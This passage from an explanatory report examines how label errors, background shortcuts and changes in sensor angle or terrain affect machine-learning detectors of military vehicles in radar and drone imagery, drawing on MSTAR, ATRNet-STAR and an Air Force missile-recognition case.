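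Engineers could lower the threshold to 0.21, which is right for netted objects if the labellers again mark 2% of non-targets wrongly. For objects in the open, the same threshold would flag anything with more than about a 19% chance of being a launcher, and analysts would have to look through many more fuel tankers. The harm depends on whether wrong labels outnumber right ones among images that look alike, which an average over the whole archive may not show at all.

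Even when *b* is only 2%, most "launcher" labels can be false if launchers are rare, because the 2% applies to every tile without a launcher. The earlier sweep of open country had 100 launchers in 100,000 image tiles. Labellers with these error rates would correctly mark 70 tiles as launchers and wrongly mark 1,998, so about 97% of the "launcher" labels would be false.

Zang and colleagues saw a similar imbalance in an experiment with recorded radar echoes from a steel buoy off the Chinese coast. The model had to separate the buoy from clutter, meaning echoes from the sea. They deliberately mislabelled some of the training data, kept the test labels correct, and measured how often the model detected the buoy at a false alarm rate of one in 10,000. With standard training, performance fell markedly as random errors increased. A more robust training method did worse when half the clutter labels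 were wrong than when half the target labels were, which Zang and colleagues attributed to the much larger number of clutter examples.

The method replaces the usual loss, −ln of the score for the labelled class, with one minus that score. If an image is labelled "launcher" and the model gives it a launcher score of 0.01, the usual loss is 4.6 and the new one is 0.99. A wrong label that contradicts what the model has learned from other examples therefore has far less influence on training. In the buoy experiment, detection stayed fairly steady until nearly half the labels were randomly wrong, though errors did more damage in rougher seas.

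The method's mathematical guarantee holds only if every example has less than a 50% chance of a wrong label, and the netted launchers don't meet that condition. The experiment included errors that varied from echo to echo, but a small neural network assigned the error rates to fit a chosen statistical distribution. Zang and colleagues did not single out the weakest echoes, which tired annotators would probably mislabel more often.

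### Radar images with planted errors

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the most direct measurements for military vehicles in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, by planting wrong labels in MSTAR. They trained on 2,747 images of ten vehicle types and tested on 2,425 others, taken from a slightly different vertical angle. To simulate random errors, they changed between 20% and 80% of the training labels to any other type. To simulate confusion between lookalikes, they changed 20% to 50% of the labels, always to one similar type, so that a T-62 tank was labelled as a T-72.

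Random label errors reduced the accuracy of plain training to 86% when a fifth of the labels were wrong, 55% at three fifths and 29% at four fifths. Errors between lookalikes did less damage when a fifth of the labels were wrong, leaving accuracy at 95%, but it fell to 72% when half were wrong.

Fu and colleagues then tried to correct for the errors during training. Their method trains two networks side by side, and each one sorts the training images for the other. A high loss is a useful sign of a wrong label early in training, before the networks memorise the errors. The method replaces suspect labels with the networks' own predictions. It also gives both networks data on 40 strong reflection points on each vehicle, because these change less with viewing angle than the image does. For comparison, Fu and colleagues ran several correction methods other researchers had developed for ordinary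 photographs.

| Training method | Accuracy with 40% random errors | Accuracy with 40% errors between lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, no correction | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Co-teaching | 89.4% | 72.1% |
| DivideMix | 94.0% | 76.7% |
| ELR | 96.4% | 76.0% |
| Co-learning | 93.1% | 88.0% |
| Fu and colleagues' method | 98.1% | 90.7% |

All five methods recover much of the loss from random errors, but three of them do slightly worse than no correction when the errors are between lookalikes. If 40% of the T-62s have the label "T-72", the wrong labels form a consistent pattern that is easy to learn, and they no longer stand out as exceptions. A team that tests its correction method only on random errors could therefore badly overestimate how well the method will work on its archive.

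Correction also helped when the test images differed more from the training images. In a test with four vehicle types seen from a much steeper angle, and 60% random label errors in training, it raised accuracy from 55% to 92%. In another test, on versions of the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the T-72 that were missing from the training set, it raised accuracy from 58% to 82% with 30% random label errors. The second test had no run with clean labels, so it doesn't separate the effect of the wrong labels from that of the unfamiliar versions.

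These figures show that wrong labels matter in radar recognition, but they don't transfer directly to an operational archive. Fu and colleagues chose which images to mislabel without regard to how hard they were to read. Each image also shows one vehicle from a known set of types, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when an analyst leaves out a launcher and the training program treats it as background.

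### Why some networks tolerate heavy noise

Older research, by contrast, seems to show that networks can tolerate many wrong labels. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports that networks trained to recognise handwritten digits stayed above 90% accuracy even with 100 randomly labelled examples added for every correctly labelled one. On small colour photographs in ten classes, a network still reached 85% with ten random labels for every clean one.

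Simple arithmetic helps explain this. If 100 random labels are spread over ten digits, each digit gets about ten. The correct digit also gets the one clean label, which brings it to about eleven, and with enough examples a network can detect that small lead. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks also learned despite errors biased towards particular classes, as long as the correct label remained the most common by a small margin.

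This result has historical value and is still a fair argument against correcting every random labelling error in a very large dataset, but it was obtained under favourable conditions. Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of clean examples fixed and added wrong ones, whereas each mislabelled launcher in an archive means one fewer correct example. They found that losing correct examples does more harm than adding wrong ones. Networks also needed more clean data as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels with ten noisy labels per clean one, and 10,000 with fifty. Fu and colleagues had about 275 images of each vehicle type, and changing 40% of the labels left about 165 correctly labelled images per type.

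The share of wrong labels a classifier can tolerate also depends on the number of classes. Oyen and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, calculated that an ideal classifier can tolerate uniform random label errors until their share reaches (*c* − 1) ÷ *c*, where *c* is the number of classes. This limit is 90% for ten classes but only 50% for a detector that chooses between "launcher" and "not launcher". Even with many classes, the limit falls to 50% if all the mislabeled examples of each class get the same wrong label, as with the T-62s and T-72s.

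Most importantly, the errors in the 2017 experiments could depend on an object's class but not on the image. Oyen and colleagues removed that restriction in tests on artificial data. The most damaging errors gave the clearest examples the label of the most plausible wrong class. Accuracy dropped significantly when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong. An enemy able to flip labels would aim for this pattern, but an archive can come close to it by accident. Clear images end up with wrong labels when a plainly empty depot keeps an outdated "launcher" label, or when nobody reports a launcher in full view.

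The effect was smaller on real photographs. Oyen and colleagues tested several correction methods on ten classes of photographs with 40% of the labels wrong. When the errors were spread over two neighbouring classes, the accuracy of one method, MixUp, fell from 86% with class-based errors to 78% with image-based ones. CleanLab's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%. At very high error rates, class-based errors sometimes did more damage than image-based ones.

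*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) bears more directly on whether a bigger archive can make up for bad labels. The experiment used small pictures of clothing and gave 35% of them wrong labels. The errors were random in one version, and in another they fell on the pictures most easily mistaken for something else, as a hurried person's errors might. With random errors, accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures rose from 70% to 89% as the training set grew from 1% of the data to all of it. With errors on the confusing pictures, accuracy reached 77% with a tenth of the data and did not improve with more, ending at 76% with the full set.

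Researchers still disagree about whether larger networks cope better with wrong labels. Rolnick and colleagues found that they do, while *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) cites work suggesting that smaller networks may be more resistant, because large ones can memorise every wrong label. Human error is also hard to simulate realistically. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) degrades images until their labels become uncertain, then compares the results with real disagreements among human annotators. For blurred or low-resolution drone footage, this seems closer to the real problem than changing labels at random.

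### Wrong labels in the test set

Wrong labels in the test set distort a model's score but do not make the model itself worse. Suppose a launcher detector is right on 95% of tiles, and 10% of the test labels are wrong at random. The detector gets credit when it and the label are both right, which happens 85.5% of the time, and when both are wrong, which happens 0.5% of the time. It therefore scores 86%, and even a perfect detector would score only 90%.

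Random errors of this kind are fairly harmless when a team is choosing between models. Diochnos shows that the measured error equals *η* + (1 − 2*η*) × the true error, where *η* is the rate of wrong labels. With a large enough test set, the better model therefore still gets the better score. A team that knows *η* can also calculate the true error. If *η* is 10% and the measured error is 14%, subtracting 10 percentage points leaves 4%, and dividing by 0.8 gives a true error of 5%.

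Random labeling errors can still badly distort the measured results for a rare target. In the sweep of 100,000 tiles with 100 launchers, if one label in a thousand is wrong, about 100 empty tiles are labeled "launcher", which doubles the apparent number of launchers. A detector that finds 90% of the real launchers would then appear to find only about 45%, because it correctly ignores nearly all the mislabeled empty tiles. A test set for rare targets therefore needs far more accurate labels than one where half the tiles show a launcher.

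If the same analysts labelled both the training set and the test set, wrong labels can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the clothing experiment, *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* scored each model against labels with the same kind of errors as its training data and against correct labels. When 15% of the labels were wrong and the errors fell on confusing pictures, the model scored 95% against the faulty labels and 84% against the correct ones. When 15% were wrong at random, the model scored 77% against the faulty labels and 90% against the correct ones. Anyone who saw only the scores against faulty labels would have trusted the worse model far more.

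The same thing can happen with launchers. Suppose a test set has 1,000 launchers, 200 of them under netting. The labellers missed 120 of the netted ones and made no other mistakes. One detector finds all 1,000 launchers and raises no false alarms. Another finds the 800 in the open and none under netting.

| Measure | Detector that finds all launchers | Detector that finds none under netting |
|---|---|---|
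| True recall | 100% | 80% |
| Measured recall | 100% | 90.9% |
| Measured precision | 88% | 100% |
| Measured F1 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Because of the faulty labels, 120 of the first detector's correct finds count as false alarms, so the second detector gets the higher F1 score. A team that picked its model by that score would field the second detector, which misses every netted launcher. More test images labelled the same way would not change the ranking. To see the mistake, the team needs test images where someone has confirmed what is under the nets by other means, such as a second sensor or a later picture with the netting removed.

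## Does the model learn the target or its surroundings?

The model usually learns some of both. Even with flawless labels, a launcher detector can base much of its score on the concrete pad under the vehicle, and it then fails when launchers are parked elsewhere. Radar researchers have measured this effect most thoroughly. On their standard dataset, a network trained on images with the vehicle blacked out can still identify the vehicle nearly three-quarters of the time.

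### Why training rewards shortcuts

Suppose half the images in a training set show a launcher, and 90% of the launchers stand on concrete pads, compared with 5% of the other objects. A model that uses only the pad, labeling an image "launcher" whenever it shows one, gets 90% of the launchers and 95% of the other objects right, for an accuracy of 92.5%. Such a model can also reduce its average loss, the penalty that training minimizes, to 0.26, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every image a score of 0.5.

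A large pale rectangle is also easier to detect than an arrangement of axles and a missile tube. Once the model has learned the pad, it learns less about the vehicle from further training. With the usual loss, each image corrects the model in proportion to the gap between its score and its label. For a launcher on a pad, learning the pad shrinks that gap from 0.5 to about 0.05, so the nine launchers in ten that sit on pads now contribute very little. The launchers parked elsewhere still produce large corrections, but if the archive has only a few dozen of them, the model can memorise those images.

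Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, found a similar sequence in a small neural network for radar images. The background's share of influence on the network's decisions rose early in training, before the network had learned much about the vehicles.

Operational archives are full of such shortcuts because nobody planned the collection to avoid them. If every image of one launcher type comes from a single garrison, the garrison's soil predicts the type. If the command tracked launchers mainly during a winter exercise, snow predicts them. A squadron with a newer camera may have flown most of the launcher missions, which makes image sharpness a clue. Filming and annotation habits can also create shortcuts. If drone crews zoom in on and centre anything they suspect is a launcher, a model can learn to recognise the zoom rather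 than the launcher.

Every label in these examples could be correct, so relabelling the archive would not help. Someone planning a collection would film launchers and fuel tankers at the same sites, on the same days and with the same cameras, so that none of these would predict the label.

### From the tank story to MSTAR

People often illustrate the problem with a story about an army that trained a neural network to find tanks but got one that recognised cloudy days. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no original source. The versions differ on whether the network had learned the weather, the time of day or how the film was developed. The incident probably never happened, and the story likely began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin raised at a conference in the 1960s.

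MSTAR, the standard radar dataset, provides a documented case with real military vehicles. Each image has a vehicle in the middle, its radar shadow behind it and clutter (echoes from grassland) around it. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of 128 by 128 images, leaving a frame of grass 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the correct vehicle out of ten 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

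Radar pulses can bounce between a vehicle and the ground, so some information about the vehicle might reach the pixels around it. This effect is unlikely to explain much of the result, because accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.9%, when Shaya used a smaller square that left more of the nearby ground visible.

A more likely explanation is that each type of vehicle stood on its own patch of grass, and that the same patches appear in the training and test images. The collection details that could confirm this are not public, but Li and colleagues found that the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness differs between vehicle types and follows nearly the same pattern in the training and test sets. They note that the height, density and moisture of grass all affect its echo. When they randomly rescaled the background so that this ratio no longer identified the vehicle type, the background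 influenced most networks less, though large networks still used its texture.

Shaya's experiment shows how much information the background contains, but not how much of it an ordinary model uses when the vehicle is also visible. *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, 2021) tested this by training a network on whole MSTAR images, then hiding parts of the test images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 27% with the vehicle hidden and to 33% with the background clutter hidden, so the network relied on the background almost as much as on the vehicle.

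Accuracy varied widely between vehicles. From the clutter alone, the network recognised 97% of the ZIL trucks and 70% of the BTR-70 personnel carriers, but none of the T-72 tanks. Some of this variation may be an artefact of the test, because a partly black image is unlike anything in the training set. Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may have defaulted to "ZIL" when it could not identify the vehicle.

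Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method, Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among several contributors. Here the contributors are the vehicle, the shadow and the clutter. The method adds each region to every combination of the others and averages the resulting changes in the score for the correct type. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also relied most on clutter.

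Swapping backgrounds is closer to what happens when an enemy moves. According to Shaya's summary of earlier work, a team led by Geng found that accuracy on MSTAR drops to 50–60% when the test vehicles appear against different clutter.

### Why an ordinary test set misses the problem

In *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (April 2026), Scharf, Trenti and colleagues deliberately linked the background of each image to its class and measured the effect. They used eight MSTAR classes, split at random into 6,626 training images and 2,840 test images. For each class, they made one speckle pattern and applied it to the background of every image in that class. They left the vehicles untouched, and the change was barely visible.

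The resulting classifier scored 99.86% on test images with the same patterns (about 4 errors) and 82.18% on the clean originals (about 506 errors). A classifier trained on unaltered images scored 99.05%, so a team with only the patterned data would have thought the flawed model slightly better. When Scharf and colleagues tied the brightness of just one background pixel to the class, accuracy was 99.3% on altered images and 92.68% on clean ones. They point out that nobody could have run this test without clean data.

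The experiment shows that a hidden link can do this much damage, but not how common such links are. The pattern was identical in every image of a class, whereas a real connection between launchers and pads has exceptions. The clean images also came from MSTAR, which has its own links between targets and backgrounds, so 82% is not an estimate of accuracy on new terrain.

Scharf and colleagues also measured how much each pixel contributed to their classifier, a tensor network (a type of model borrowed from quantum physics). The altered pixel stood out clearly. In the version trained on unaltered images, most of the important pixels were on the vehicles. This differs from what Belloni and colleagues found, perhaps because of the type of model, or because shrinking the images to 32 by 32 pixels removed some of the grass texture.

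A little arithmetic shows why drawing a test set from the same archive hides the fault. Let *s* be the share of test images with the usual background for their label, *a* the model's accuracy on those, and *b* its accuracy on the rest. The overall score is

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

If *s* is 98%, *a* is 99% and *b* is 40%, the score is 97.8%. A random split gives the test set roughly the same *s* as the training set, so adding more test images from the archive only makes the 97.8% estimate more precise. If the enemy moves half its launchers to unfamiliar ground and *s* falls to 50%, the same model scores 69.5%.

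A team could score the model separately on unusual images, but it would have to know which feature to sort them by. If every launcher in the archive stands on a pad, the team has no images of launchers off a pad to test on.

The group of test cases that reveals whether a model has learned the target or its surroundings can be very small, as it is in satellite images of damaged buildings. Buildings near each other usually suffer similar damage, so a model can do well by judging a building from its surroundings. In *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) sorted the 53,850 test buildings in xBD, the main public benchmark, by whether their damage matched that of their neighbours. Only 3.6% clearly did not match, so a model could get all of those wrong and still score above 96%.

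Guo and colleagues then tested nine models, all of which missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among intact ones. To check that the surroundings were responsible, the researchers moved intact buildings into damaged neighbourhoods without changing the buildings' pixels. Excluding floods, the models classified 73–87% of these intact buildings as damaged. Missile and artillery strikes often leave one ruined building in an undamaged street, so this weakness would matter to a force assessing its own strikes.

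### Do varied data and large models solve it?

One reply is that MSTAR is old and small, and that a larger archive with more varied scenes would break the link between vehicle and ground. ATRNet-STAR is a good test of this, because Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built it partly in response to MSTAR's "pseudo-correlation between target and background". They imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The project took nearly two years, including six months for eight people to collect the images and another four for 14 labellers and two inspectors to annotate them.

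When Liu and colleagues split the images at random, their best model reached 96% accuracy. When they trained on the two simplest scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested on the other three, accuracy fell to between 13% and 34% for models that used ordinary brightness images. They suspected background interference, and Shaya later measured it by training the same network on different parts of the image.

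| Test | Whole image | Vehicle only | Background only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 98.5% | 73.3% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 87.3% | 63.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 30.8% | 6.9% | 2.5% |

In the random split, the network saw all five kinds of scene in training, yet it identified the vehicle from the background alone 63% of the time. Liu and colleagues mention a probable reason, which is that they did not move the vehicles often because doing so took time and money. A random split therefore puts images of a vehicle on the same spot in both the training and test sets. Adding scenes does not remove a shortcut if each vehicle still has its own spot. Variety helps when the background changes independently of the label, which requires many types of vehicle to appear at each site.

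In new scenes, removing the background improved the network's accuracy by only 8 percentage points. Accuracy had fallen by about 74 points, from 97% on held-out images of the training scenes to 23% in new scenes. Most of the loss must have other causes, such as buildings and trees that hide parts of a vehicle or add their own echoes. The "vehicle only" images still included some ground, because Shaya kept a square larger than the typical vehicle. Even so, background shortcuts are probably only part of the difficulty of recognising vehicles in a new place.

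Shaya's results count against another reply, that large pretrained models have seen so much that they no longer need shortcuts. Shaya compared SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, with ConvNeXt, which had been pretrained on ordinary photographs and produced the figures in the table. The two were almost equally accurate on whole images. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X was more accurate by 6 points on MSTAR and 4 on ATRNet-STAR, so it had learned to extract more from the background.

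This may be because SARATR-X learned by filling in hidden parts of images, which rewards knowledge of terrain, though Shaya did not test that explanation. In new scenes SARATR-X reached 16.8%, lower than ConvNeXt's 22.8%. Liu and colleagues had found that SARATR-X did better than ConvNeXt, so it is unclear which network is better. The comparison does show that pretraining on radar images hasn't solved the problem.

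Results on everyday photographs are similar. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five families of modern models, some trained on billions of captioned pictures. The models did between 5 and 11 points worse when objects appeared with things they are rarely seen with than when the same kinds of object appeared with their usual companions, such as a dog with a frisbee. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not narrow it.

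Changing the training images has worked better than adding more of the same kind. Gairola and colleagues pasted objects into pictures next to things they rarely appear with. This reduced the gap by up to 23 points on synthetic test images, but by at most 1.6 points on real photographs. *ContextShift* (2026) also reports that changing objects' surroundings during training helps object detectors.

Guo and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about such fixes. Earlier researchers had retrained a damage model on images with a single ruined building pasted into an intact scene. The retrained model found 88% of the pasted ruins but did no better on real buildings that differed from their neighbours, because it had learned what pasted buildings look like.

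Cropping out the background may be simpler when every vehicle already has a box around it, as in Shaya's tests. There, cropping lowered scores by 3.5 points on the familiar scenes of ATRNet-STAR and raised them by 8 on new ones, a trade-off that a force expecting to fight somewhere new might gladly accept. However, *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) notes that real targets vary in shape and size, which makes them hard to separate cleanly from the ground.

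### When is context worth using?

A model that ignored a target's surroundings would lose useful evidence. Launchers are heavy and have to travel by road, so a long shape on a track is more likely to be a launcher than the same shape on a cliff. Sometimes the label itself depends on the surroundings. In xBD, a building surrounded by floodwater counts as damaged, which is why Guo and colleagues analysed floods separately.

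The pad example shows both the value and the danger of context. Suppose a vehicle's shape makes it 80% likely to be a launcher, or odds of 4 to 1. In the archive, a launcher is 18 times as likely as another object to stand on a pad. If shape and surroundings are independent evidence, a pad raises the odds to 72 to 1, or a probability of about 99%. Without a pad, the probability falls to about 30%. Both figures are correct as long as launchers stand on pads as often as they did in the archive.

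Suppose the enemy disperses its launchers so that only 10% of them stand on pads, while other vehicles stay where they were. A vehicle with the same shape away from a pad now has a 79% chance of being a launcher, but the model still puts the chance at 30%. With an alert threshold of 50%, the model does not flag it. The enemy can also cause false alerts by parking ordinary lorries on the pads.

How long a piece of context stays useful depends on why it appears with the target. A heavy launcher needs roads because of its weight, and the enemy can't easily change that. Using concrete pads is a habit that a commander can end in an afternoon. The soil colour at one garrison appears with the target only because of where the drones flew. The most durable context is often the least specific. Fuel tankers also need roads, so roads help a model decide where to look but do little to help it tell a launcher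 from a tanker. Concrete pads distinguish the two well, but only while the enemy keeps using them for launchers.

The proportions can also change without any action by an enemy. In xBD, excluding floods, 10% of damaged buildings have mostly intact surroundings. In the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes, the figure was 43%. A model that had learned from xBD how much to rely on a building's surroundings would rely on them too much in İslahiye.

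Guo and colleagues kept the two kinds of evidence apart by adding two small models to each existing one, without retraining it. The first uses only the building. The second also uses the surroundings, but it was trained on images with swapped neighbourhoods, so it learned to give the surroundings less weight. The way the models combine depends on the type of disaster, since the water around a building matters in a flood. The additions reduced the number of intact buildings misclassified as damaged because of a damaged neighbourhood by 40–69%, and overall accuracy held steady or improved. Errors on real buildings that differed from their neighbours fell by only 8–18%.

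A launcher detector could use the same design, with one score for the vehicle and another for the site. Analysts would then see when an alert depended mostly on a pad, and engineers could reduce the weight of the site score once the launchers dispersed. This adjustment would still depend on someone finding launchers in unexpected places, where the detector is least likely to flag them.

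## What happens when the sensor, the terrain or the enemy changes?

Accuracy usually falls, and a large change in viewing angle causes some of the biggest drops. On radar images of 40 vehicle types, networks identified 83–89% of vehicles at their training angle but only about 26% when the angle changed by 45 degrees. Correct labels would not have prevented this, because a vehicle looks different from the new angle. Change is also the best argument for training on uncurated data, because the enemy may repaint, move or replace much of what an archive shows before a team finishes cleaning it.

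### Inputs, frequencies and meanings

Distribution shift can affect the images, how common the targets are, or what the labels mean. The images change when the launcher command buys a sharper camera, flies its drones higher, or films through snow or smoke. The launchers are the same, but the model receives images unlike those in its training set, which statisticians call covariate shift. Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, about half its overall rate.

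Targets can become rarer or more common, for example after an air campaign has destroyed most of the launchers. If the surviving launchers look the same as before, engineers can correct the model's scores without retraining it. They convert each score to odds, multiply by the ratio of launchers to other objects in the field, and divide by the same ratio in the training set. Suppose half the training tiles showed a launcher, but only 100 in 100,000 do in the field. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which the correction changes to 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. The command needs a reasonable estimate of how many launchers remain, and getting one may be the hardest part.

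An object's meaning changes when it should get a different label even though it looks the same. Suppose the enemy's army sells several hundred old lorries to haulage firms. A detector trained to label that type as military will now mislabel lorries driven by civilians, and a better camera won't help because the lorries haven't changed. Someone has to notice the sale and change the labelling rule. A detector that only names the type of lorry would still be correct, but its users shouldn't treat the type as proof of military use.

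### Why the same vehicle looks different

A radar image depends heavily on the depression angle, the angle below horizontal at which the sensor looks down. A vehicle blocks the radar pulses from reaching the ground behind it, leaving a dark shadow in the image. On flat ground, the shadow's length is the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle.

The radar also places each echo by its distance from the aircraft. The roof of a vehicle is closer to the aircraft than the ground below it, so the roof appears shifted towards the sensor. This effect is called layover. On an image projected onto a map, the shift is roughly the height multiplied by the tangent of the angle. For a launcher three metres high, the two formulas give these lengths:

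| Depression angle | Shadow | Layover |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 11.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 17° | 9.8 m | 0.9 m |
| 30° | 5.2 m | 1.7 m |
| 45° | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 60° | 1.7 m | 5.2 m |

The image changes very little between 15° and 17°, but by 60° a long shadow has almost disappeared and the roof has shifted several metres across the image.

The bright points also move. A flat metal plate reflects radar like a mirror, so it appears bright only when it faces the sensor. The side of a vehicle and the ground beside it form a corner that reflects pulses straight back to the sensor, but the echo weakens as the vehicle turns.

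Crews also change how a vehicle looks in an image by turning a turret, opening a hatch or strapping on fuel drums. A launcher with its missile tube raised has a different shape from one with the tube lowered for driving. MSTAR, the 1990s radar dataset, includes several versions each of the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the T-72 tank, with differences in details such as side skirts, according to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026).

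In an infrared image, a vehicle stands out only if it gives off more or less heat than the ground around it. Metal warms and cools faster than soil, so a parked launcher may look bright on a sunny afternoon and dark before dawn. In between, it can match the soil's temperature and nearly vanish. After a drive, its engine, exhaust and tyres are hot, but different hot parts are visible from the front, the rear and above. An archive of launchers filmed on the move therefore has little information about how a cold one looks.

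### Small and large changes of angle

In MSTAR's standard operating condition, the test images differ very little from the training images. Researchers train on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test on the same vehicles at 15°. Extended operating conditions involve larger changes, such as a different angle, another version of the vehicle or a different amount of noise in the image.

The usual extended tests suggest that recognition stays accurate when the radar's angle changes moderately, but less so when it changes more. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports 94% accuracy on four vehicle types for a network trained at 17° and tested at 30°. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) compared many methods on three types, and their average accuracy fell from 98% at 30° to 76% at 45°. ATRNet-STAR, the newer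 Chinese dataset, is much harder. Liu and colleagues trained ten networks on its 15° images, and the table gives the best result at each steeper angle.

| Dataset and vehicle types | Training angle | Test angle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, 10 types | 17° | 15° | 99% |
| MSTAR, 4 types | 17° | 30° | 94% |
| MSTAR, 3 types, average of methods | 17° | 30° | 98% |
| MSTAR, 3 types, average of methods | 17° | 45° | 76% |
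| ATRNet-STAR, 40 types | 15° | 30° | 63% |
| ATRNet-STAR, 40 types | 15° | 45° | 45% |
| ATRNet-STAR, 40 types | 15° | 60° | 21% |

The two datasets are not directly comparable. Guessing gets a third of the answers right with three vehicle types, but only one in 40 with 40 types. ATRNet-STAR also has more cluttered scenes.

*Physics Inspired Hybrid Attention for SAR Target Recognition* (2023) gives another reason the MSTAR figures overstate how well a fielded model would do: researchers normally train a separate model for each extended test. The model that scores 98% at 30° only has to distinguish three vehicles, whereas a fielded model has to handle every condition at once. The paper therefore reports results for networks trained once, on all ten types at 17°, and then given several tests. They scored 87–98% at 15°, 85–96% when the test included unfamiliar versions of the BMP-2 and T-72,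 and only 57–66% on a mixture of images from 15°, 30° and 45°.

Even the scores on that mixture understate the drop, because about 27% of its images came from the easy 15° angle. One network scored 98% in the 15° test and 64% on the mixture. If it also got 98% of the mixture's 15° images right, it got only about half of the others right.

Other sensor changes can matter much less. Liu and colleagues trained on one radar frequency band and tested on another, and the best network still scored 89%. The direction a vehicle faces mattered far more. When the training images covered only a 60-degree range of headings, the best network scored 29% on the other headings. Among those, it did best on the 60 degrees that mirror the training range, probably because the left and right sides of a vehicle look much alike. Liu and colleagues wrote that they had found no good method for handling changes of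 scene or angle.

### Does a more varied archive help?

Shaya used ATRNet-STAR to test whether collecting images from more angles would fix this. Every network trained on the same number of images, 230 per vehicle type, and only the angles varied. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the images over two or three angles did not improve these averages.

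Training on images from irrelevant angles could even reduce accuracy. A network trained only on 30° images identified 71% of vehicles seen from 45°. When Shaya replaced half of the training images with ones from 15°, accuracy dropped to 64%. A team with a fixed labelling budget should therefore start with images taken from angles close to those its drones will see. Shaya did not test whether adding angles helps when the total number of images also grows.

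A larger set from one angle may not be enough either. Liu and colleagues had over two and a half times as many 15° images per type as Shaya. Their network, which was of the same kind, scored 9 points higher at 30° and 4 points higher at 45°, but no higher at 60°. The training methods differed, so the comparison is rough.

Shaya's most worrying result for an operational archive is that adding images of some vehicle types from a new angle can make a network worse at identifying other types from that angle. In this experiment, 30 vehicle types had training images at both an old angle and a new one, while another ten had only the old angle. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the network correctly identified just 9% of vehicles from those ten types at the new angle, compared with 22% when no type had training images there. It mislabelled nearly 90% of them as one of the 30 well-covered types.

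Shaya attributes this to the network using the look of the new angle as a clue to the vehicle's identity. The launcher command could easily create the same problem. Suppose a new satellite looks almost straight down and has photographed thousands of fuel tankers but no confirmed launchers. After retraining on its images, the detector may call a launcher a tanker because none of the labelled vehicles from that satellite was a launcher. The problem would be hard to spot from overall accuracy, since the well-covered types scored 69% at the new angle.

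As a simple precaution, Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst if its angle is far from those in the training data. The system knows the angle of each image, so it can calculate the gap to the nearest training image of every candidate type. This requires only that the team kept the angle data, which hurried curation can lose.

### The Air Force's 25% model

The best-known military example is an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a report on the news site Defense One, covers a 2021 description of the program by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official.

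The program's first data came from a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. Developers then gave it data from another sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, although its stated confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

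The 90% was the program's own estimate of its accuracy on the new data. Simpson gave no measured accuracy for the first sensor, so the figures don't show a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%, though people often retell them that way. If the program had put a confidence of 90% on each of 100 answers, an operator would have expected about ten mistakes, but there would have been 75.

A model can give strange images high confidence scores because training adjusts the scores only on images in the training set. In a simple two-class model, the score comes from a weighted sum of features, and a sum of 2.2 gives a score of 0.90. If a new viewpoint doubles the strength of those features, the sum rises to 4.4 and the score to 0.99, whether or not the object is a missile.

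The case rests on one official's account, and the published version includes neither the number of test images nor a definition of "accurate". The sensor's angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the angle alone may not explain the drop in accuracy. The radar experiments make a drop of this size plausible. Simpson did not conclude that the Air Force should give up on AI for finding targets.

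Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, calls such systems brittle, meaning they fail outside a narrow set of assumptions. In the Defense One report, she traced the problem to training sets with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. A military often can't get more pictures of an enemy's missiles the way a car company can send out another vehicle to film more pedestrians.

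### Is newer data better than cleaner data?

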